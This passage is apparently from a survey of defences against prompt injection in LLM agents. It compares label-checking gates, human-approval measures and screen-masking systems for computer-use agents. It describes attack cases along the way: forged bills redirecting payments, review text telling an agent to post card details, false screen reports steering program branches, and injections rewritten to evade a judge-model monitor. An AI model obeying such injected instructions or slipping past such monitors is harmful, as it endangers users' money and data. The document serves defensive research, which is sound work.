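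The security figures are less informative about newer models. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks, and 0.9% of the attacks on it succeeded. That rate rose to 3.0% with attacks written specifically for the benchmark's scenarios. Li and colleagues suspect that such models have been trained on the common attack templates, and they present AgentDyn mainly as a test of usefulness.

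### Why one count is 20 and another is 6

Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require dynamic planning, while Costa and colleagues classify about 20 as data-dependent. The two groups measure different things. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions suits all possible data. Li and colleagues say a task requires dynamic planning if the agent can't predict the necessary actions from the user's request.

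The Paris hotel task is data-dependent because the agent should book in some cases and not in others. But the request states the condition and both outcomes, so a planner can write them down in advance. A planner cannot do this for a file of unknown instructions. If the six dynamic tasks are among the 20, the other 14 or so are probably like the hotel task, with branches the planner can foresee.

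The larger number better indicates what Fides loses when its policy bars untrusted text from influencing any decision. The smaller one is closer to what a program with branches loses if its policy lets outsiders affect which branch runs. Both numbers depend on human judgement about data that AgentDojo doesn't contain. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure of six but cites AgentDyn for it, so this isn't an independent count.

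### The bill in the file

One AgentDojo request is to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". Li and colleagues use it as an example of a task that an agent can plan from the start: read the file, then send the money. The task can also be planned in advance under Costa and colleagues' definition, because the reader can extract the account number and the amount, and the planner can pass both on by name without reading them.

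When a user asks an agent to pay a bill in a file, the file is data, because it supplies the values for an action the user chose, but it is also an instruction to pay a certain sum to a certain account. An injected order to pay an attacker also specifies a sum and an account. Because the user asked the agent to follow the file's instructions, looking for text that sounds like an order won't separate an honest bill from a forged one.

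The payment rule in the Fides tests allows a forged bill to be paid. Also requiring a trusted account number prevents this, but it blocks legitimate bills as well. When Girrens and Wang enforced such requirements, the share of AgentDojo runs that reached plan execution fell from about 81% to 37%.

Xiang and colleagues point out that one rule for all payments can be both too strict and too lenient. CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo's payment tool requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill sent from a particular email address, the rule would block the payment if the account details were in the email. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop, the rule is satisfied because the user named Joe. But the agent looks up the price online, where a hostile web page could raise the amount, and the rule doesn't check where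 the amount came from.

Asking a model to judge the payment doesn't solve the problem. The Kairos monitor refers doubtful actions to a second model, which compares them with the user's request. When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the injections to get past the monitor, 8.8% succeeded, against 52.4% with no defence. According to *Kairos*, the attacks that still worked targeted tasks in which the user had delegated authority to a document. The user had in a sense authorised the document's contents, and the judge treated them as authorised.

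A gate could check the account number against evidence from outside the file, such as last month's payment or a list of verified suppliers. Seip and colleagues use this kind of endorsement for software packages. The check would be enough for most regular bills, but a person would probably have to confirm the account for the first bill from a new plumber.

A file of open-ended instructions gives its author more power than a bill does. When a user asks a model to pay a bill, the user has chosen the action, and an attacker can change only the recipient and the amount. If the request is to "do what the file says", the file's author chooses the action too. A limit on payments would contain the damage from a forged bill, but it wouldn't stop the model from following a file's instruction to change the user's password.

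### Changing the plan without handing it over

Even harmless data can make a plan useless. Xiang and colleagues imagine an agent that plans to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and finds that the service has moved to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan keeps calling the old address. They also consider an agent that fixes failing software tests. Each error message determines which file to open next, and each repair can produce a different error. A planner could prepare for a few likely faults, but not for all of them.

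They conclude that general-purpose agents need to change both their plans and their policies during a task, and that code alone can't always tell a good change from a bad one. A program can detect that the agent is trying to use a new web address, but not whether the address is relevant to the user's request. They would let a model decide, but show it only a structured description of the proposed change instead of the web page or email behind it. This would give an attacker less room to influence the decision. They propose this design but report no experiments.

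*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, uses "controlled continuation" to mean the search for another route after a label check has blocked the current one. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) explain why an agent needs another route by proving that once an untrusted page has tainted the conversation, nothing the agent reads later can remove the taint.

APPA's main remedy is to do the reading in a disposable copy of the conversation:

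1. Before anyone reads the page, the agent defines a form for the answer. The form can include numbers within set limits or choices from a list, but no free text.
2. The software copies the conversation, including its label, and the copy reads the page.
3. The copy fills in the form, and code checks that the answers fit.
4. The software discards the copy and gives the original conversation only the completed form.

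For example, a support agent could learn a ticket's number, severity and affected component without reading the ticket. It could then use those answers to choose its next step, and unlike a planner with a fixed program, it could do so at any point in a task.

As with Willison's fixed categories, the answers can still be false, so an attacker could write a ticket that is falsely marked with the highest severity. Developers must decide in advance whether to trust the completed form. If they treat it as untrusted, it still taints the original conversation.

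When a call is still blocked, APPA's gate reports what would make it acceptable, such as completing an earlier step or getting approval for that exact call. The approval can come from fixed rules, a person or another model, but code enforces limits on what each may approve.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on two benchmarks. It completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks in AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks based on common security threats to agents, and 87% to 91% in Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows. None of 1,320 attack episodes succeeded. On Bench-Corp, the gate reduced completion by only a few points. Comparable agents with permissive settings completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.

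Most of that usefulness came from the ways to recover. With one of the models, completion on Bench-Corp dropped to 56.5% without the disposable copies and to 35.0% without the suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in either case. The results come from only 44 different tasks, repeated many times, and the policies closely fit the workflows. APPA also did much better than two versions of Fides, but Kravchenko and colleagues configured those versions themselves, using policies that left out several of the rules Bench-Corp tests.

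Another approach keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planner chooses one step at a time, and controls its actions more selectively. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes such a system, which completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 29 for an adapted version of CaMeL. Under attack, it completed 57% and CaMeL completed 31%. CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks, while a few got through SecureClaw.

Kairos postpones the decision instead. Its code permits actions the policy clearly allows, refuses those a rule forbids, and holds the rest. The agent continues as if the held action had happened, working on a temporary copy of the files or with a stand-in reply. A second model later examines the held action along with everything the agent has done since.

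Waiting can produce evidence that wasn't available at first. In an example from *Kairos*, a setup guide leads an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides do the same, so the monitor holds the change. The agent carries on, and the script runs inside the isolated environment and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks this, and the judge then discards the script. Kairos can't postpone everything, because an agent that requests a web page needs the real page before it can continue.

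When there was no attack, Kairos with GPT-4o completed 51.7% of AgentDyn tasks, almost as many as the 53.3% completed with no defence. Under attack, it let 1.7% of attacks succeed, but task completion fell to 37.1%, against 55.5% with no defence. Much of this loss occurred when later steps depended on a held action. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

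On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, the full *Kairos* system completed 85.1% of the tasks, compared with 82.7% for an unprotected agent, and 2.7% of attacks against *Kairos* succeeded. Without the judge, the monitor refused everything its policy couldn't approve, and completion fell to 42.7% with no measurable improvement in security. Each configuration ran only once, on simulated tools, but the drop in completion is too large to blame on chance. Half of the completed work therefore depends on giving the judge model authority over doubtful actions, and the judge reads some of the same untrusted text as the agent.

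## How often a person must still decide

In a benchmark, a task usually fails when the gate refuses an action, because there is nobody to ask. In ordinary use, the software can ask the user, who may know, for example, that a bill is genuine. The refusal then takes a little of the user's time, but the task can continue. A gated agent's usefulness depends partly on how often users must decide, and its safety depends on whether they decide well.

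### An uneven comparison

Many agents without label checks already ask for approval. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot Chat makes read-only tool calls by itself but needs the user's approval for others. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers overlook these existing approvals when they measure the drawbacks of a gate. The paper comes from Microsoft, and several of its authors also built Fides.

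The usual test treats every refusal by the gate as final and compares the result with an ungated agent whose actions all go ahead, as if someone were there to approve each one. On AgentDojo, this comparison shows losses of up to 30%, but part of that loss occurs because the gated agent has no person to ask for approval.

The argument holds only if the ungated agent would have asked for approval. Someone who runs a coding agent in bypass mode approves nothing, so the usual comparison correctly shows what a gate would take away from them. Kolluri and colleagues are considering security-critical work, where they think people need approvals or something equally strict in their place.

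### Counting the requests

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of times a person has to step in, added up over the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions per task. If there are n tasks and task i needs vᵢ interventions, then

- load = the sum of vᵢ over the completed tasks
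- TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) ÷ n

TCR@0 is the completion rate with nobody to ask, and TCR@∞ is the rate with unlimited approval.

This example compares two agents on five invented tasks. One agent asks a person before every consequential action. The other has a gate that checks labels, and it asks only when a call breaks the policy.

| Task | Asks before every consequential action | Asks only when the label check fails |
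|---|---|---|
| Count today's appointments | Done, 0 requests | Done, 0 requests |
| Send the schedule to the boss | Done, 1 request | Done, 0 requests |
| Forward three emails to a colleague | Done, 1 request | Done, 0 requests |
| Create an event if someone asks to meet | Done, 1 request | Done, 1 request |
| Carry out three errands listed in an email | Done, 3 requests | Failed after 4 requests |
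| **Load** | 6 | 1 |
| **TCR@0** | 20% | 60% |
| **TCR@1** | 80% | 80% |
| **TCR@∞** | 100% | 80% |

When there is nobody to ask, the gated agent scores 40 points higher than the other agent. With unlimited approval it scores 20 points lower, because it failed one task even with a person's help. The usual comparison makes the gated agent appear 40 points worse, because it compares that agent's 60% with the other agent's 100%.

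The load leaves out the four requests in the failed task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this is justified because in most failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy, and a person would soon have noticed and stopped it. But the rule also makes an agent that fails the hard tasks appear to need few decisions from a person. With GPT-4o, Fides had a load of 7.8 on AgentDojo and completed 56% of the tasks, while a basic agent had a load of 59.4 and completed 72%.

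### Approving an action or endorsing the data

A person can help a blocked agent in two ways: by approving one particular call, or by endorsing untrusted data so that the planner can read it without tainting the conversation. (Seip and colleagues' system endorses some values automatically.)

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten items after that single decision.

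Endorsing the email is riskier than any one of the ten approvals. A user who approves the items one at a time can refuse a strange payment and allow the rest. If an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user endorses the email without spotting it, the gate will treat that item as trusted too. Both measures count the endorsement as one intervention, regardless of how long the email is or how carefully the user has to read it.

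Kolluri and colleagues did not add an equivalent way for users to mark private data as public. Whether someone should release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user approves each call that would release it.

### A planner that knows the policy

The planner in Fides isn't given the rules the gate enforces. It may reveal a hidden value it doesn't need, which taints its conversation, and the gate may then refuse its next call. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of Fides to avoid such mistakes. Its tool descriptions show the planner which calls are consequential and which send data out, and the planner tracks its conversation's label.

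Before revealing a hidden value, the planner is supposed to use a planning tool to state why it needs the value and which calls it plans to make next. It then chooses whether to request endorsement. If no consequential action will follow, it can read the text without asking, since the taint will do no harm. The gate is unchanged, so the planner can influence which questions the user gets but can't waive approval for a forbidden call.

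In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Neither request needed a consequential action, so Prudentia revealed the calendar entries and the email and finished without any interventions. The count of zero slightly understates how much the user had to decide, because the link came from an untrusted email and the user still had to choose whether to click on it.

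The table shows the AgentDojo results for three OpenAI models, averaged over five runs without attacks. A person must decide on every consequential action under "Basic", but only on calls that fail the policy check under "Basic with labels".

| Model | Agent | Completed with no help | Completed with unlimited help | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| | Basic with labels | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
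| | Fides | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| | Basic with labels | 42.5% | 70.1% | 34.6 |
| | Fides | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| | Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| | Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

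With o3-mini, label checks alone cut requests to the user by about a third without reducing the number of completed tasks. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as Fides. It completed slightly fewer tasks, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks with nobody to ask as the basic agent did with unlimited approval, so there was no loss even in the comparison that Kolluri and colleagues consider unfair. Prudentia's worked examples and planning step, which the basic agent lacked, probably explain part of this. With unlimited help, Prudentia was about 8 points ahead of the basic agent, which label checks can't directly explain.

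Knowing the policy did not help a weaker planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of the tasks without help, while Fides completed 50.3%. Prudentia also cost more to run, at roughly 4 to 6 cents per task depending on the setting, compared with about 1 cent or less for the basic agent with labels.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Across four models, the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, and the planted instructions diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases. None of these instructions diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every test.

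But WASP has only two user tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one. Neither is data-dependent, because the agent can find the right button without reading what strangers have written. Prudentia hid all user-written text from the planner, which didn't need it. The result of zero approvals shows that a gate can remove approvals entirely from work of this kind, but it gives little indication of how often Prudentia would have to ask for approval on tasks that depend on what a page contains.

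### Whether people catch bad requests

Both measures assume that people approve correctly. Kolluri and colleagues took both measurements without attacks, assuming that a person would grant every request in a completed task. For attacks, they assumed that a person would review and stop any harmful call. They acknowledge the danger of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them without much thought.

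Fatigue matters more under a label-checking gate than the number of requests suggests. The gate requests approval when untrusted text may have influenced an action or when private data may be about to leave. Its few requests are concentrated where an attacker has the best chance of doing harm, so a user who approves them by habit removes the protection there.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 97%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because if only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether people notice bad requests requires planting some.

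In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the study to support replacing manual approval with its own classifier, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

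Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

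Some people avoid the questions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its coding agent Codex run any command beginning with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of the 105, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a setup script with no indication of what the script would do.

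### Fewer requests or better ones

One remedy is to ask the user less often. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox and needs permission only to go outside it. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. OpenAI gave those 720 to a second model, which approved 713 and left three for the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

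A system can also learn more from each answer. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which turns approvals into rules with a limited scope. If the user has permanently allowed the agent to read two files in a project folder, ConLeash can offer a rule for reading other files in that folder. The rule would not cover writing to them or reading files marked as sensitive. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may have approved only out of tiredness.

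People don't necessarily become stricter when they get fewer prompts, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let 40.4% of these go ahead. Another group first set general rules, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group let 60% of the unrequested actions go ahead, mostly by approving them when asked.

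An approval in this study isn't always a mistake. In the group that was asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Some members of the group with rules also joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the result counts against the idea that people consider each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them.

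The information in an approval request may matter more than how often a person is asked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

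They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
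| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows could plausibly range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers also did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because reviewing requests was their whole job and half the requests were bad. A developer who sees one dangerous command a month has much less reason to stay alert.

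A gate that tracks labels has some of the information an approval prompt needs, including which sources influenced an action. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing this information to the user but leave the design to future work. The software would have to take it from its own records, because an agent that has read an injection might describe its request misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues' design does this, and it also ties the approval to the exact inputs so the agent can't change them afterwards.

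People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing agents almost always examined an action when asked to confirm it, for example before placing an order. This is mildly encouraging for endorsement, which replaces many small decisions with one larger one. But users may reject plans because they are clumsy, which is easier to see than danger.

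Endorsement also requires people to spot manipulation inside a document, and they are bad at this. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people ordinary work to do, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised. When people saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. Technical experts did slightly worse than everyone else. None of these people had been asked to vouch for a document, and being asked might have made them more careful. Still, few users could safely endorse a long email after a quick look.

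Because people can make mistakes when approving actions, the completion rate without approval is the safer figure to rely on. With GPT-5, the basic agent completed 72.3% of AgentDojo's tasks with unlimited approval and 35.1% without any. About half of the tasks it completed therefore needed a person's approval, compared with about a tenth for Prudentia.

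## Agents that work through a screen

When an agent calls a tool for sending email, a gate can check the recipient against a rule. Many programs have no such tools, so some agents use a computer the way people do, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. These computer-use agents can in principle operate any application, but they are the hardest to put behind a gate.

### What a click means

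A click is a pair of coordinates, and Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click can log the user in, delete data or open a hostile website, depending on what is under the pointer. A rule such as "the recipient must be trusted" can't be applied to a click, because it has no recipient.

The agent also sees trusted and untrusted content in the same image. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from an online shop. The product page combines the shop's own menus and buttons with customers' reviews and other companies' advertisements. One review contains an instruction for the agent to post the user's card details in a reply. Buying the bow tie and posting the reply both take a click, so what a click means for security depends on the site.

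Labels don't solve this on their own. If a whole screenshot has a single label, one review on the page makes the whole screenshot untrusted, and a gate that allows only trusted decisions would block every click after the planner first sees the page. Researchers have tried hiding the entire screen from the planner, and covering only the parts that outsiders can write.

### A program for every possible screen

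In CaMeL-NOVA, Foerster and colleagues' system, the planner never sees the screen. As in CaMeL, it writes a complete program before anything runs. The reader is a model that can interpret images, and most steps of the program follow the same pattern:

1. The reader describes what is on the screen.
2. Another model call compares that description with a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible".
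3. The interpreter uses the verdict to choose one of the program's branches.
4. In that branch, the reader finds the position of a named item, such as the "accept" button, and the program clicks there.

One test request was "Browse the natural products database". The planner had no way to detect that the browser was already showing drugs.com, which has a section of that name. GPT-5's program had separate branches for a website, an empty search page and the desktop, and it tried the open site's search box before searching the web. Gemini 3 Pro's program had fewer fallbacks and soon searched for other databases from the model's training data.

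Planning for so many situations makes the programs long. The table gives averages per program. The middle column is for planners that had no instructions to observe and verify before acting.

| | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, basic instructions | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's report | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

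About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA program are fallbacks that don't run in any given run of the program, but they are still useful. With three attempts at each of 60 tasks, the longer programs that include fallbacks solved 35 tasks at least once, while the basic programs solved 11.

### The best of five attempts

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance. That figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which solved 109 tasks without a guard when limited to 15 steps. CaMeL-NOVA tried the same 109 tasks five times each and solved 62 (56.9%) at least once. It solved 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt.

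The 57% figure assumes there is a way to tell which of the five attempts worked. The benchmark can also reset the computer between attempts, whereas on a real machine a failed attempt may already have sent an email. However, the comparison also puts CaMeL-NOVA at a disadvantage, because the unguarded agent scores 100% on these tasks by definition, although it would probably fail some of them on a second run. Still, a user who gets one attempt should expect a result much closer to 28% than to 57%.

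The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but that figure compares the best of three attempts under CaMeL-NOVA with a single attempt by UI-TARS, a small open model. With one attempt each on the 339 tasks that software can score, the guarded system solved 51 and UI-TARS alone solved 60. The guarded system also used a much larger model as its planner.

The planner affects the results far more than the reader does. With three very different readers, CaMeL-NOVA solved 39, 40 and 41 of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. With nine planners, it solved between 4 and 12 of a set of 17 tasks. GPT-5 solved the most, but it solved only 3 on the first attempt, while Grok-4 solved 5. GPT-5 gained more from extra attempts because its programs varied. Claude and the two Gemini models wrote much the same program each time, so they tended to repeat their mistakes.

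Foerster and colleagues expect better reasoning models to make this design more useful, but an early independent test is discouraging. Seip and colleagues ran the design on 36 OSWorld tasks with two newer planners, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna. It completed 8.3% of the tasks with each model, while unguarded agents completed 58.3%. Some of the extra loss may come from differences in the software around the models.

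CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unguarded agent. Foerster and colleagues also built Fides-NOVA, which has the planner choose one step at a time and lets it see yes-or-no answers about the screen. Fides-NOVA solved about as many tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because the software resent the whole history to the planner at every step.

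### What a false report can do

An attacker can't add an action to a CaMeL-NOVA program, but many of the program's choices depend on what the reader returns. In branch steering, the attacker makes the reader return something false, and the program follows a path that the planner wrote for a different situation. For example, most browser programs include a step that closes cookie notices. If the reader misidentifies an advertisement as a cookie notice, the program clicks on it and opens a site the attacker chose.

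The damage depends on what the program already contains. Foerster and colleagues work through the possibilities:

| What the attacker wants | What the program must contain | False reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| To send the agent to another website | A routine step, such as closing a cookie notice | One |
| To make the task fail | Any step that looks for something on the screen | One |
| To move money or submit a form | A payment or submission, with the user logged in | At least two that fit together |
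| To steal data | A step that reads the data and one that sends it | At least two |
| To trigger an action the program lacks | | Impossible |

The most harmful attacks are also the hardest to carry out, and they work only when the user has asked for something sensitive. But the fallbacks that make CaMeL-NOVA useful also give an attacker more targets. A typical program has 24 branches that depend on a model's report, compared with about two in AgentDojo.

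CaMeL guards against false values by applying a policy to each tool call. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out because a click contains nothing for a policy to check. They tried comparing the reader's answer with the page's underlying code, and having a second model compare it with the screenshot. The first check caught 6 of 10 attacks, and the second caught 5 of 10 attacks of a more advanced kind. The first also raised false alarms in 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second in 3, nearly always by mistaking a genuine cookie notice for a fake. An agent with both checks used 6.57 times as many tokens as an unguarded one. Both checks rely on a model's judgement, so they can't offer the kind of guarantee that the fixed program does.

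### Covering what outsiders wrote

A planner that can see the trustworthy parts of the screen doesn't have to predict everything. A web page's code usually keeps each review or comment in its own container. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this structure to replace the untrusted containers with boxes marked "review" or "advertisement" before the planner gets the page. The planner then works step by step like an ordinary agent. If it needs something from a box, it asks a reader, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

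Masking reduces usefulness very little when someone has labelled the page correctly. On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without, although half the tasks required information from hidden boxes. The typical cost rose by 5% to 84%. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to less clutter on the page. On a working copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, the masked agents failed mainly at tasks that needed free text from a stranger, such as reporting what feature someone had requested. They completed those tasks when a person approved each text answer before the planner read it.

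Labelling correctly is the hard part. Nikolić and colleagues would like site owners to do it, and found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough. They also had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that a hostile page couldn't influence the result. It missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted content on Booking.com, 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit. Seip and colleagues got much worse results when they tested the method, with 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text staying visible, depending on the model. They counted individual items instead of kinds of content and used a broader definition of "untrusted", so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the method leaves visible whatever it fails to label, so an attacker could exploit any miss.

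Masking also does not prevent false answers. Suppose the agent has to pick one project from a list and asks the reader about each entry. A hostile entry can mislead the agent just by making the reader answer "yes" when asked whether it is the project the user wants.

Prismata limits what the agent can press as well as what it can see. A model decides whether the user's task requires each button, based only on the button's wording and the containers around it. Fixed code then disables the buttons that the task doesn't need. An agent that is buying a bow tie can't press "reset password", even if a review contains an instruction to do so.

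An attacker could still mislead the model with text in one of the containers around a button, but this seems to be rare. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real websites and found that only 1.2% contained anything an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases, the page's structure included a warning beforehand, such as a "Reviews" heading.

On WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, Prismata cut the average success rate of attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. The share of tasks completed without attacks fell only from 29.9% to 26.6%, but the agent was weak even without Prismata, so the small drop is weak evidence of how much a stronger agent would lose. Prismata works only on a page's text, not on screenshots. Code enforces its restrictions, but a model chooses them, so their quality depends on how accurately the model identifies what the task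 requires.

### Starting from a black screen

SA-CUA (Seip et al.) reverses the default. The software starts with the content of every page and document blacked out and uncovers only the regions that a rule identifies as the operator's own. A missing rule therefore makes the agent less useful rather than less safe.

The rules refer to the accessibility tree, a description of the screen that software provides for people who use screen readers. It describes desktop applications as well as web pages. A model writes the rules from a copy of the tree with the text removed. It then reads the text once to check the rules, and can delete rules during this check but not add any. A hostile page could therefore cause something to be covered, but it could not cause anything to be uncovered.

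A region's content is untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator could change it. The time of a forum post is untrusted because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" next to it is trusted. SA-CUA makes an exception for short items such as prices and dates, which can't carry an instruction.

The black regions also let a gate check clicks by where they land. SA-CUA treats clicking and typing as consequential actions and refuses them when the target is covered. The agent can still press a site's genuine "delete account" button, but the planner that makes this decision receives only trusted content.

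Seip and colleagues labelled more than 20,000 items on 160 screens by hand to test the rules. The rules hid all untrusted free text, but they also hid 77% of the trustworthy items when Qwen3.8-27B wrote the rules and 62% when GPT-5.6-Luna did. The planner therefore has to work without seeing most of the legitimate content.

### A package name from a forum

Many tasks depend on something a stranger wrote. SA-CUA endorses a value from such a source only if it matches an expectation formed without seeing it. The termcolor example, in which a user wants a Python package for coloured text and a forum thread recommends one, works like this:

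1. The thread is black on the planner's screen, so the planner has the reader find a package name in it. The software rejects any answer that doesn't have the form of a package name.
2. The planner receives a variable, not the name. It can't read the variable or use it in a command yet.
3. The planner requests endorsement. A model that has seen neither the thread nor the name answers a question based on the user's request, such as which Python package prints coloured text. It answers "termcolor" from its own knowledge.
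4. Ordinary code compares the two names. They match, so the software marks the value as trusted and the planner can type the installation command.

A malicious package in the thread wouldn't match, so its name would stay untrusted. An honest recommendation can also fail to match if it names a different package that works just as well. To allow for this, the planner can list a few acceptable names beforehand and use the thread to choose among them.

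Anyone can publish a package in Python's public index, so checking that the package exists wouldn't be enough. That check is enough for the standard software archive of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, because only approved maintainers can add programs there. SA-CUA therefore needs different evidence for each kind of value. For example, it looks up a colleague's address in the user's contacts and a version number in the developer's official list of releases.

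An agent can still complete the task after a mismatch. In one run, a thread contained the address of a software project with one letter changed. The model produced a different address from memory, and a search on GitHub confirmed it. The agent then installed the genuine project, so the attack failed and the user still got what they wanted.

### How much SA-CUA completes

The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. The first three sets of tasks include attacks and the last two don't.

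| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, unguarded | Completed, unguarded | Completed, CaMeL version | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting and voting (42, mostly from WASP) | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Installing and configuring software (65) | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Tasks with a false value planted (78) | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld (36) | | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
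| Nikolić and colleagues' ten websites (99) | | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or the CaMeL version. Commenting and voting don't require the agent to read what strangers wrote, which is also why Prudentia could complete its WASP tasks without any approvals.

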